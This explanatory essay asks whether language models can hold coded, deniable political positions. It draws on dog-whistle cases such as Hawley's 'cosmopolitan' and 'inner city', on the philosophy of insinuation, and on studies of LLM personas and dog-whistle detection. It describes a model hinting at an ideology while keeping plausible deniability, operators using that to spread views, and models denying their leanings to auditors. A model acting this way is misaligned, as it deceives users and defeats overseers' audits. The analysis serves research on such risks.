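# Can language models hold coded, deniable positions without stating them outright?

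## The question and the terms it needs

Coded political speech means one thing to the general public and another to a smaller group that understands the code. Politicians and anonymous posters both use it to reach supporters without the consequences of saying the thing outright. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of human text, which includes coded speech. The question is whether a model trained or steered toward an ideology can hold a position by hinting at it without stating it, and whether it can keep this up when someone asks what it meant.

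### A senator's "cosmopolitan"

On 16 July 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. In the prepared text, which his office published as *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), he blames the country's troubles on a "cosmopolitan consensus", a "cosmopolitan class" and a "cosmopolitan economy", and calls for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment".

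Most hearers take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or well travelled, and Hawley's speech supports that reading. He describes people who think of themselves as citizens of the world, and quotes four academics who criticise national loyalty or put allegiance to humanity above it.

"Cosmopolitan" can mean Jews to a hearer who knows the word's other history. The World (2017) cites Volker Ullrich, a biographer of Hitler, who calls it an "anti-Semitic fighting term" that both Nazis and Bolsheviks used. In The Forward's *So, Is ‘Cosmopolitan’ An Anti-Semitic Slur Or Not?*, the Slavic scholar Russell Valentino explains that a Soviet official could attack a Jewish intellectual as a "rootless cosmopolitan" without having to say "Jewish". The American Jewish Committee, an advocacy group, lists "cosmopolitan elite" in its glossary of antisemitic terms as a present-day code word of the far right, and illustrates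 the entry with a Facebook post whose writer spells out the meaning with "Just say 'Jews.'"

Critics put this reading to Hawley within days. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported both sides of the exchange in *Senator’s speech on ‘cosmopolitan elites’*. Hawley answered that the "liberal language police" had lost their minds, and that he was using "cosmopolitan" as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, for a person whose first allegiance is to humanity as a whole. He later posted a video of Barack Obama describing an international elite as "cosmopolitan in their outlook", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, and asked whether the same people would call Obama antisemitic. The columnist Rich Lowry (2019) sided with Hawley in *‘Cosmopolitan’ is a perfectly fine word for cosmopolitans*, calling it a perfectly good word in its appropriate context.

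The text doesn't settle whether Hawley intended the second meaning. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found "nothing outwardly anti-Semitic" in the speech but thought that some of its phrases might resonate with extremists. Its regional director in St. Louis, Karen Aroesty, said that Hawley may not have meant to offend anyone but should apologise, according to Washington Monthly. Nussbaum would not comment on the speech, but told JTA that people have often attached the label "cosmopolitan" to Jews to imply disloyalty. The case is useful because all of this fits both an innocent speaker and a calculating one. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), a study of coded rhetoric and language models, uses "cosmopolitan" as its main example. In its diagram, the in-group understands the coded meaning, while outsiders understand only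 the literal one, which the speaker also falls back on when confronted.

### Four terms for indirect speech

A dog whistle is an expression that has an ordinary meaning for most hearers but also conveys an additional meaning, or signals the speaker's identity, to a particular group. Hearers who know the code are the in-group, and the rest are outsiders.

Strategic ambiguity is wording that a speaker deliberately leaves open so that different hearers can read it differently. It doesn't require coded language. A party that promises "sensible" immigration rules lets a restrictionist and a liberal each imagine the rules they want. In *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition*, Bräuninger and Giger (2018) argue that parties have a reason to do this whenever ambiguous messages can win votes from separate groups.

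Insinuation means conveying a claim by implication while keeping it off the record. In the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's account, a speaker utters a sentence with a harmless message, L, to get across an unstated and risky message, Q. When someone objects to Q, the speaker claims to have been "just saying" L. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* gives the old example of Henry II, who supposedly asked whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. His knights understood him from the situation, without any special vocabulary, and killed the Archbishop of Canterbury. The king denied having ordered anything.

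Plausible deniability is a speaker's ability to disown a meaning when challenged, without anyone being able to show that the speaker lied. Nobody has to believe the denial. Camp points out that everyone involved in a successful insinuation may know what the speaker meant and still be unable to show that the denial is a lie. Philosophers disagree about why. A test of a language model therefore has to measure both whether readers can guess the position and whether they can show that the text expresses it.

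One sentence can fall under several of these terms. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper about double meanings, describes speakers who intend a word to have different senses for different audiences, or more than one sense for the same audience, with one kept deniable. The paper notes that this overlaps with insinuation.

### How a language model gets a persona

A model can hold a position only if something stays the same from one answer to the next. Researchers call this the model's persona, the character whose beliefs and manner its answers express. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that a persona's values must be consistent, though its behavior can vary. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one persona. By that standard, a speaker who words a message differently for two audiences hasn't changed persona.

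A model's ability to portray hidden motives comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Predicting well requires a grasp of whoever is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a pretrained Claude model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he secretly wants the same job, and David writes her a lukewarm one. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and what a man in his place would put in the letter. So a model trained only to predict text can already write a character who conceals a motive behind acceptable words. Whether it can be that character over many turns of conversation is a much harder question.

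Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn the general predictor into a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues see this step as selecting and refining one character, "the Assistant", from the many that pretraining supplied, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Anyone with access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fine-tune it again toward another character. Fine-tuning can work without demonstrations of the desired behavior. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German, and the model then replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

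Using a system prompt takes less effort than retraining because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator, or whoever runs the service, gives the model before the user's first message. It selects among characters that the model can already play. The other characters are hard to remove. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove personas such as "sycophantic" and "impolite" from six models. With one standard method, a Llama model lost much of its ability to reproduce its old rude answers (a measure of how long a stretch it could still match fell from 0.219 to 0.042), but its score for forgetting the rude persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. It had unlearned particular answers but was still rude in new ones. Their own method, which edits the model's internal states, worked much better but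 moderately reduced general ability. If political personas behave the same way, deleting a list of known code words from a model's output would leave the persona that produced them in place.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far as the model runs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes finding a direction, v, for a trait by recording the activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, and taking the difference. Adding a multiple of v to an internal state h in a later run, giving h + αv, pushes the answers toward the trait, and subtracting it pushes them away. In Anthropic's tests, a model steered with the "sycophancy" direction began to flatter its user. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of one open model, OLMo-3,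 and found that they still largely worked for steering after the model had become an assistant.

Flattery and rudeness appear in nearly every sentence, whereas a political position can go unmentioned for a whole conversation. These experiments therefore show that a model's character can change, and what changes it, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can hold a position without stating it.

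### Five abilities

Holding a coded position takes at least five separate abilities.

1. Recognising codes. The model has to know that "cosmopolitan" has a second meaning, for whom, and in which contexts.
2. Writing for two audiences. It has to produce text from which the in-group recovers the message and outsiders don't. Knowing what a code means is reading comprehension; this is composition, with two readers in mind at once.
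3. Carrying an ideology beyond its training topics. A model that has learned a line on immigration has a persona only if the same outlook turns up, unprompted, when the subject is schools or trade.
4. Leaving the position unstated. The outlook has to shape the answer without appearing in it as a claim.
5. Answering follow-ups without disclosure or disavowal. A follow-up is a later question that asks the speaker to explain, confirm or deny what an earlier statement meant.

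A model can have some of these abilities and lack others. One that can explain every entry in a dictionary of dog whistles may still write clumsy ones that any outsider would notice. Another may express an ideology faithfully on every topic but state it in the first line, so it has the third ability but not the fourth. Those two abilities are in some tension, because the harder someone trains a model toward a view, the more inclined it may be to state it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests all five abilities together, so a result on one is evidence about that ability only.

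### Four replies to a follow-up

Suppose a speaker did mean the coded sense of "cosmopolitan", and a listener asks about it. The speaker has four replies available.

| Reply | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal retreat | Insists on the innocent meaning, and so keeps the position deniable | "I meant people who feel at home anywhere." |
| Disclosure | States the hidden meaning outright | "I meant Jews." |
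| Disavowal | Drops or condemns the position | "That idea is hateful and I reject it." |
| Refusal | Declines to answer | "I won't discuss my choice of words." |

People sometimes worry, or hope, that a model with a coded position will "collapse into explicit statements" under questioning. That phrase covers only disclosure. Disavowal is the opposite failure, in which the model falls back on being a well-behaved assistant and never expresses the hidden claim. A model that refuses to answer avoids both outcomes, but the listener learns from the refusal that there was something to ask about.

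We can use the table only if we know what the speaker meant. But an innocent speaker and a guilty one can give the same answer word for word, which was the problem with Hawley. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting the position in the model beforehand, but an outside observer of a commercial chatbot cannot.

### What coded speech is not

Two other behaviours, slant and open refusal to give a view, can look similar. Slant is content or emphasis that favours one side without announcing it, whether or not anyone is meant to decode it. A chatbot that always gives three arguments for a tax cut and one against has a slant. It may well sway its readers, but no in-group receives a message that the rest miss. A chatbot that openly refuses, for example by telling its user it would rather not take sides on abortion, hides nothing by saying so and may not have a position at all.

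Measurements can easily fail to separate evasion from insinuation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which studies whether hidden intentions in language models escape detection, includes a category called strategic vagueness and uses a second model as judge. The judge's instructions cover both avoiding a definite answer on a controversial topic and using qualifiers like "possibly" to insinuate an idea without committing to it. Because the judge returns a single yes or no, a "yes" could mean either an evasive answer with no position behind it or an insinuation, and only the insinuation is coded speech.

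### Why the answer matters

An operator who wanted to spread an unpopular position through a chatbot would find coded speech very useful. People quickly notice open extremism, as they did when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. A model that only hinted would protect its operator in two ways. The operator could point to an innocent reading of the words and, if that failed, blame the model. If the model's weights are public, the operator can also remove any external filters the developer supplied, as Li and colleagues note.

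The other concern is auditing. The obvious way to find out whether a model has a hidden lean is to ask it, but the evidence on whether this works is discouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' reports about their own behaviour with what they actually did. On sycophancy, rewording the question in informal language or slang either left a flat denial in place or produced a near-constant admission, which was equally uninformative. On a second test, one slang wording, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, produced answers that correlated with actual behaviour (about 0.47), but only for one model. These tests did not cover political positions, and a model that denies a habit may have no access to the fact. But an auditor could not tell that denial from one given by a model with a hidden position.

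## How coded speech works and why it can be denied

Hawley defended "cosmopolitan" by pointing to its ordinary meaning, which nobody disputes. People disagree about where its coded meaning comes from. If it is part of the word itself, a language model would need a secret vocabulary. If listeners infer it from what they already believe, the model would need a good understanding of its readers' prejudices. If the word signals what sort of person is speaking, the model would need a recognisable character of its own.

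### Does the word have a second meaning?

Much of the research concerns the phrase "inner city". It literally refers to a crowded, poor, high-crime part of a city, but many Americans hear it as a reference to Black people. In *Code words in political discourse* (2017), the philosopher Justin Khoo argues against the simplest explanation, that the phrase has two meanings. "Funny" can mean humorous or strange, so we can say without contradiction that Smith is a funny man who isn't humorous. If "inner city" could mean "poor and African American", we could also say that Smith is an inner-city pastor who lives and works in the suburbs, but that sounds like a mistake.

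Another philosopher, Jason Stanley, treats the racial message as a background assumption built into the word's meaning. Similarly, anyone who says "John stopped smoking" assumes that John used to smoke, and can't add that he never did without contradicting themselves. Khoo replies that people can deny the supposed assumption behind "inner city". Someone who says that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of them white, may have the facts wrong but hasn't contradicted themselves.

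So Khoo drops the second meaning altogether. On his account the listener does the work:

1. A politician says that food stamps mainly benefit people in the inner city.
2. The listener already believes that most people in the inner city are poor African Americans.
3. The listener concludes, perhaps without noticing, that food stamps mainly benefit poor African Americans.

The politician has said only the first of these, so the rest is easy to deny. A listener who opposes food stamps because of the third step can also deny it, telling other people, and themselves, that the objection is to spending on cities. The politician need not have intended any of this. Khoo describes a speaker who has no beliefs about the racial makeup of the inner city and still produces the same effect.

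An experiment published in 2007 by the political scientist Ismail White, which Khoo describes in detail, fits this account well. White measured white participants' prejudice by asking how well words such as "hardworking" and "lazy" described Black and white people as groups. Participants then read an invented news story in which a congressman called food stamps a safety net for "African American", "inner city" or "poor" families, or for American families in general. Prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. Among readers of that version, the most resentful whites were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least resentful. The congressman was defending food stamps, so nobody in the story was trying to stir up racial feeling. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could have coded effects on its readers without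 holding any position.

The account explains the effect of "inner city" by listeners' beliefs about city districts, so "densely populated, high-crime urban areas" should have the same effect, and it may well not. Khoo answers that people can believe something about a place under one description and not under another. That is true, but it weakens the theory by making it compatible with either result. He also takes seriously a rival explanation, that the phrase triggers racial feeling by mere association. If so, the effect should appear even when a speaker mentions the phrase only to criticise it, or when it is shown too briefly to read. Some evidence supports this explanation. In a Republican advertisement from 2000, the word "RATS" appeared for a thirtieth of a second, and a later experiment found that flashing it made viewers rate the attacked candidate more negatively. Khoo leaves open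 whether the effect comes from inference or association.

### A signal of who is speaking

In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners noticed nothing, but evangelical Christians recognised a line from the hymn "There's Power in the Blood". In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018) finds two possible messages in the phrase. One is a claim about the power of Christ, though some Christians told Saul that this reading would make the sentence heretical. The other is that Bush talks the way evangelicals do, and so is one of them.

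The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready build their theory on messages of the second sort. In *Signaling without Saying*, they argue that a dog whistle mainly has social meaning, the kind of information that an accent gives about a speaker. They distinguish it from a slur and from an ordinary implicature, which a hearer works out from what the speaker literally said. McCready's *Dogwhistles. Ideology and trust* (2020) divides dog whistles into two types. An identifying dog whistle covertly signals that the speaker has a certain persona. An enriching dog whistle also changes the message, but only for hearers who have recognised the persona. Suppose a candidate promises to deal with inner-city crime. A listener who has already decided that the candidate is a racial conservative may take this as a promise about Black offenders, while other listeners take it as one about crime.

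The persona theory is closer to Khoo's account than it first appears. Khoo allows that the beliefs behind an inference can be about the word instead of its subject, so a hearer who knows the hymn can infer that Bush is a Christian. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* describes Henderson and McCready as adding social meaning to Khoo's inferences. The remaining dispute is whether the speaker sends a signal or the hearer merely draws an inference. Anyone can utter a phrase that happens to set off an inference, but a speaker who signals a persona must also avoid saying things that someone with that persona would never say.

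### Who is meant to notice

Saul sorts dog whistles by whether the target audience is aware of them. Bush also made a point of opposing *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that no Black person could be a US citizen. This puzzled people outside the target audience because hardly anyone defends the ruling. But opponents of abortion often compare it with *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that then protected abortion rights, and they could take Bush to mean that he wanted *Roe* overturned. Saul calls this an overt dog whistle because its target audience consciously understands the message, while outsiders miss it. *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) uses the fuller name "overt code dogwhistle".

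A covert dog whistle works on people who don't notice it. The best-known case is the 1988 television advertisement about William "Willie" Horton, a Black prisoner who attacked a couple in their home while on weekend release from a Massachusetts prison. George H. W. Bush's campaign used Horton's crimes against Michael Dukakis, the state's governor. The advertisement showed Horton's photograph and never mentioned race. Saul argues that it brought viewers' existing racial attitudes to bear on their choice of president, without any hidden statement for them to decode. She compares covert dog whistles to deception, because both fail when the audience sees what the speaker is trying to do.

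This distinction affects how a text can be tested for coded content. In-group readers can explain what an overt dog whistle means but not a covert one, because they don't notice it. In practice, a covert dog whistle may also be very hard to distinguish from slant.

People can also produce dog whistles without meaning to. News programmes repeatedly showed the Horton advertisement in stories about negative campaigning, which gave it most of its audience. Saul calls these repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles". When a language model produces a coded phrase, unwitting repetition must be the first explanation to rule out, because the phrase may appear thousands of times in its training data in articles by people who meant nothing by it.

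### What an insinuator leaves out

An insinuation is something the speaker wants the right hearer to recognise. In 2017 Donald Trump told James Comey, then director of the FBI, that he hoped Comey could let "this" go, meaning the investigation of Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. Comey told a Senate committee that he took the remark as an instruction. Senator James Risch then read Trump's words back to him, and Comey agreed that the words themselves were not an order.

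Camp explains that this move works because the message depends on assumptions that are obvious to the people in the room but hard to prove to anyone else. Comey had to infer the message from the circumstances. He was alone with the president, knew how sensitive the subject was, and had formed a view of what sort of person Trump was. Trump's defenders only had to describe a different setting in which the words would have been harmless. Chris Christie, then governor of New Jersey, called Trump's words "normal New York City conversation."

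According to Camp, a speaker can plausibly deny a message only if another reading fits the words and the conversation so far, and would have been a reasonable thing to say. If the risky message is the only reasonable reading, or if every reasonable reading leads to the same objectionable conclusion, the speaker is accountable for it. Camp disagrees here with the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that nobody can ever pin an insinuation on a speaker, because the speaker can always lie about private intentions. By Camp's standard, an outsider can judge a chatbot's answer without settling whether the chatbot has intentions.

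### What each account predicts about a challenge

The accounts agree that a speaker can usually deny the hidden message, but they differ on what the denial achieves.

| Account | What carries the unstated message | What follows when someone objects |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson and McCready | The persona that the speaker signals | The speaker can deny belonging to the group, and the objector has to argue from who normally talks that way |
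| Saul, on covert dog whistles | Attitudes that the audience already has | The effect weakens once listeners notice it, whatever the speaker replies |
| Khoo | Listeners' own beliefs about the subject | The speaker may be telling the truth, but listeners can still draw the inference |
| Camp | A message that the speaker wants recognised | The denial holds while another reasonable reading exists |

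An exchange from 2014 shows how a typical challenge fails. Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, spoke of a "tailspin of culture" among men in "our inner cities in particular". Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, called these code words for "black". Ryan answered that he was talking about family breakdown and poverty, including rural poverty, and that it had "nothing to do with race". He had retreated to the literal meaning of his words, and Lee had no way to prove that he meant anything more.

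Khoo thinks Lee made a tactical mistake by basing her accusation on what Ryan meant. He suggests she should have said that most Americans picture the inner city as poor and Black, so they will hear the remark as being about Black neighbourhoods whatever Ryan intended. Ryan could not then defend himself by citing his intentions. This advice follows from the theory, but Khoo offers no evidence that audiences respond to it. Following the advice would also avoid a common counterattack. When Barack Obama said in 2008 that his opponents would point out that he didn't look like other presidents, John McCain's campaign complained that Obama was calling McCain a racist, and Obama's campaign had to back down.

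An insinuation puts the listener in an awkward position too. Camp points out that a listener who objects has to state the hidden message, and the speaker can then reply, "You said it, not me." A listener who asks for clarification may take on responsibility for the idea. Comey chose to insinuate in return by telling Trump that Flynn was a good guy. He later explained that this was his way of not agreeing to the request.

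### Deniability comes in degrees

In *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* (2007), the psychologist Steven Pinker used game theory to examine why people hint even when everyone understands the hint. He dropped the usual assumption that people in conversation always cooperate. In his best-known example, a driver caught running a red light asks the police officer whether they can "take care of the ticket on the spot". *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* (Fus-Holmedal, 2025) also discusses this example.

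The driver doesn't know whether the officer takes bribes. If the driver openly offers one, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. If he only hints, the corrupt officer still lets him go, but the honest one may have too little evidence for an arrest and just write the ticket. The driver keeps the benefit of the offer but avoids most of the risk. James Lee and Pinker (2010) call such a person a strategic speaker, someone who chooses how much to leave unsaid based on what each kind of listener is likely to do. The hint only has to leave the honest officer less certain than an arrest requires, even if it fools no one. Fus-Holmedal argues that the driver's denial would not be very plausible, but would be far more plausible than a denial of "I will give you money".

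The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou proposed a definition of deniability in 2023, which Berstler summarises in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*. A speaker has deniability toward a person, for a given action, if the denial leaves that person without good enough evidence to treat the accusation as a reason for that action. Suppose a white estate agent tells a Black couple that they might be happier in a "more transitional neighborhood", and says "Oh goodness no" when they ask whether this is because they are Black. The couple may find the denial absurd, but on this view they still can't properly lodge a discrimination complaint, because they don't know what the agent meant. They might, however, have enough evidence to find another agent.

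Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, argues that the gap between confidence and knowledge fully explains plausible deniability. Someone who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has excellent reason to believe it will lose, but doesn't know that it will. Peet thinks an insinuator's audience likewise has excellent reason to believe the speaker meant something, but doesn't know it. If Peet is right, a speaker could keep deniability even when every listener is nearly certain what the speaker meant.

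Berstler accepts that evidence matters but argues that social rules can protect a speaker even when everybody knows what they meant. One rule confines insults to an unofficial channel. For example, Lucy tells her colleague Michael, "Of course, you wouldn't like this job candidate." He can insult her back in the same style, but he would break the department's rules if he asked why she thinks he is narrow-minded. Another kind of rule protects open secrets. The law can protect speakers in a similar way. *Bronston v. United States* (1973) arose from a bankruptcy hearing, where a creditor's lawyer asked a witness under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had had one for about six months. He had also had one himself, but he had not committed perjury because he never denied it.

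A chatbot probably gets little of this social protection. Michael has to go on working with Lucy, but someone questioning a chatbot can ask the same rude question twenty times and lose nothing. So a model's deniability would have to depend mostly on what its words leave uncertain.

Experiments on deniability are harder to interpret than the theory suggests. *Those are Your Words, Not Mine!* cites research in which speakers are more committed to some kinds of implied content than to others, but this is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a speaker had in mind. *Communication and deniability* (2023) criticises existing experiments, including its own, because they mostly target something other than deniability, such as how far people hold a speaker responsible for what was communicated. They also don't adequately control for people's more considered judgments about what the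 speaker intended, which take into account reputation and the arguments on each side. A participant who rejects a denial might think it is false, or might think the speaker should face consequences for the remark anyway. The same confusion could affect attempts to measure deniability in models.

### How suspicion builds up

A single remark is rarely enough to show that a speaker holds a coded position, but a long conversation contains many remarks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how quickly the evidence from those remarks can add up.

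Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 5% chance that a speaker belongs to a political group, and knows that members use a certain kind of term five times as often as other people. Of 1,000 such speakers, 50 would be members. If half of the members and a tenth of the non-members use such a term in a given speech, 25 members and 95 non-members will use one. A speaker who uses one therefore has a 25 in 120 chance of being a member, or about 21%.

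A 5% chance of membership is odds of 1 to 19, and each use multiplies the odds by five. So after *n* uses the probability of membership is 5ⁿ / (5ⁿ + 19).

| Uses | Hearer who knows the code | Hearer who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 5% |
| 2 | 57% | 5% |
| 3 | 87% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 5% |

The speaker has admitted nothing, and each term still has its innocent meaning. If members and non-members are equally likely to say "I'm nothing of the sort", a denial shouldn't change the hearer's estimate, which stays at 87%. But an outsider who reads the same conversation has no reason to be suspicious, and may think the informed hearer is paranoid.

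The example also shows why using the code is risky for the speaker. Each use makes supporters who know the code more confident about what the speaker means, but it has the same effect on any journalist or researcher who has learned the code from a glossary.

These numbers assume that the uses are independent and that the terms stay much more common among members than among outsiders. Often the uses aren't independent. Someone who picked up a phrase from a newspaper column may repeat it all evening, and ten repetitions are then little more evidence than one. If outsiders adopt the terms, as news programmes adopted the Horton story, the ratio falls. When members are only twice as likely as outsiders to use them, three uses raise the hearer's estimate that the speaker is a member to just 30%. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes a similar process as a life cycle, in which users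 weigh the benefit of a dog whistle against its deniability. It analyses dog whistles by their sensitivity and specificity, roughly how reliably the in-group gets the message and how reliably everyone else misses it.

87% confidence is plenty for deciding not to trust someone, but probably not enough for a public accusation. On Peet's view, even 97% confidence is not knowledge. So repetition first makes a denial implausible, but the speaker may remain formally safe for much longer.

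### Do coded appeals fail once people recognise them?

The political scientist Tali Mendelberg argued in *The Race Card* (2001) that American politicians could express racist views openly before the 1930s. By the end of the 1960s, in her account, most white voters no longer wanted to think of themselves as racist, but many still held what psychologists call racial resentment. This includes the beliefs that Black Americans face little discrimination and that they owe their disadvantages mainly to a poor work ethic. Politicians who wanted those voters had to appeal to this resentment without sounding openly racist. Lee Atwater, a Republican strategist, said that slurs had started to backfire by 1968, so politicians moved on to "forced busing" and "states' rights", and later to tax cuts.

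If this is right, a coded appeal should stop working when someone points it out, because voters then check their reaction against the norm. The Horton campaign seems to follow this pattern. Dukakis had a large lead in the polls before the advertisement and lost it as the story spread. In October the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Commentators ridiculed the charge but discussed it widely, and Dukakis began to recover. As Saul says, poll movements alone don't prove much, because much else happens in a campaign. She gives more weight to survey data from the time, which showed that racially resentful voters with more exposure to the advertisement were more likely to favour Bush, and that this link began to weaken after Jackson spoke.

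Saul reports that in Mendelberg's experiments, people who saw an implicitly racial advertisement showed a sizeable relationship between racial resentment and policy preferences, while those who saw an explicitly racial one showed no such relationship. Similarly, in White's food stamp study, the phrase "inner city" activated prejudice but "African American" didn't.

Two other experiments show how little it takes to activate racial attitudes. Hurwitz and Peffley (2005) asked people whether they would spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes, but half were asked about "violent inner city criminals" instead. Racial attitudes were unrelated to answers to the first version but strongly influenced answers to the second, with racial conservatives more likely to choose prisons and racial liberals more likely to oppose them. Valentino and colleagues (2002) tested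 versions of a Bush advertisement that attacked wasteful government spending. All the versions used the same words, but some added images of Black families receiving help. Racial resentment affected viewers' choice of candidate even when the pictures were neutral, such as the Statue of Liberty. The relationship disappeared when the advertisement showed Black families as hard-working, so an appeal can lose its effect without being exposed.

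The claim that explicit appeals fail has held up less well. Gregory Huber and John Lapinski (2006) found in survey experiments that implicit racial appeals were no more effective than explicit ones, though Mendelberg disputed their methods. Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek (2018) reported that openly racial messages now activated racial attitudes too, and argued that the norm had weakened. In philosophy, O'Donnell's *When Code Words Aren't Coded* (2020) argues that politicians now often express quite explicit racism, and that a theory in which they depend on code can't explain why this works. When Saul first drafted her paper, she expected an overt racial dog whistle to fail because its audience would recognise it as racist, but after Trump's election she was "not at all convinced" of that.

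The older and newer results are compatible if exposing a coded message works by embarrassing the people it influences. Jackson could make the Horton advertisement less effective because many of the people it influenced didn't want to be racist. Explaining the code doesn't weaken the message for an audience that feels no such embarrassment. For that audience, a coded message is useful mainly because it keeps outsiders from objecting.

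### Covering an explicit statement

A speaker who says something openly racist can add what Saul calls a racial figleaf, a remark that makes people doubt whether the statement, or the person who made it, is really racist. Fus-Holmedal lists the common forms: denying the charge in advance ("I'm not a racist but…"), mentioning Black friends, or reporting only "feeling like" saying the offensive thing. The figleaf can come with the statement or long afterwards.

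When Trump announced his candidacy in 2015, he said of the people he claimed Mexico was sending to the United States, "They're rapists", and soon added, "And some, I assume, are good people." In the 2016 vice-presidential debate, Tim Kaine accused Trump of having called all Mexicans rapists. Mike Pence pointed to the "good people" remark, and fact-checkers correctly rated Kaine's version false, since Trump had never said "all". But people can accept "they're rapists", like "mosquitoes carry malaria", without thinking it true of every case, so the qualification barely weakened the claim. Saul argues that a figleaf only has to create some doubt, not persuade anyone that the speaker is innocent.

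Figleaves make replies to a follow-up harder to sort. A speaker who answers a challenge with "I condemn all forms of prejudice" seems to disavow the position, but may never withdraw the original claim. Chatbots readily produce such general disclaimers. Only a further question about the claim itself can show whether the model has dropped it.

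## Whether models recognise coded language

A model can't use "cosmopolitan" to hint at a position unless it has learned what the word means to antisemites. Even a model that can define this coded meaning when asked may miss it in a speech, or see it in an innocent use of the word. A model that handles well-known terms may also fail to recognise one that appeared after its training ended.

### Defining a listed term

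Most later work relies on the glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. The glossary lists 340 English-language dog whistles, most of them American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. The team asked GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, what the terms meant, using 12 differently worded prompts. Mendelsohn then read all 5,760 answers.

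The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-3 gave a term's covert meaning. When the prompt only asked what the term meant, GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers. Adding the word "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, adding a definition of a dog whistle raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning at least once for about 80% of the terms, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a code.

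GPT-3 identified politicians' coded language more often than that of internet forums. It gave the covert meaning in 56% of answers about terms from formal speech, but in 29% of answers about online slang. The gap widened when Mendelsohn and colleagues prompted it to generate dog whistles. Over many attempts, it produced 69% of the formal terms in the glossary and 13% of the online ones.

The study did not establish how GPT-3 had learned the codes. It might have picked them up from extremists who used them, or from articles that exposed them. If a model learned them from articles, it would know mainly the codes that journalists have already explained to outsiders, which would limit its ability to speak in code itself.

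### Reading a term in context

Many terms in the glossary are innocent in most of their uses. "Cosmopolitan", for example, is also the name of a cocktail. Mendelsohn and colleagues tried GPT-4 on a handful of real examples, and it correctly explained Hawley's "cosmopolitan elite" and Ryan's "inner cities". It also identified "did you see Kyle?" as covertly white supremacist, but gave a false explanation. White supremacists use the phrase because "see Kyle" sounds like "Sieg Heil".

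In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with 100 texts, half of which contained a dog whistle. Some of the other texts used a listed word innocently. The researchers compared four models with 62 crowd workers, and the table gives the accuracy of the workers and the two best models. The models were first given a few worked examples.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
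|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the text contains a dog whistle | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Identify the dog whistle | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

A model often answered correctly that a text contained a dog whistle and then picked out the wrong phrase, one that was provocative but not coded. Beating the crowd workers is also limited evidence of skill, because most of them were presumably outside the in-group. Comparing models with members of the in-group, or with experts on it, would be a better test.

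GPT-4 did much better when the prompt named the term, gave its coded meaning and asked which of ten sentences used it that way. Kruk and colleagues repeated the question and kept only the answers that stayed the same. Up to 96% of the sentences GPT-4 then marked as coded were in fact coded. Kruk and colleagues used this method on 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congressional Record, and the 16,550 marked as coded became the Silent Signals dataset.

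In a manual check of 400 of these examples, 85.3% were correct. The figure rises to 89.4% if it includes words with a different coded meaning from the one in the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals.

Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who referred to a coded idea without endorsing it. In 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney said that Muslims abroad feared the United States was about to turn its campaign against terrorism into "a war against Islam". GPT-4 marked this as a dog whistle. It found the right association but misjudged the speaker, which is a serious mistake if dog whistles mainly signal who is speaking.

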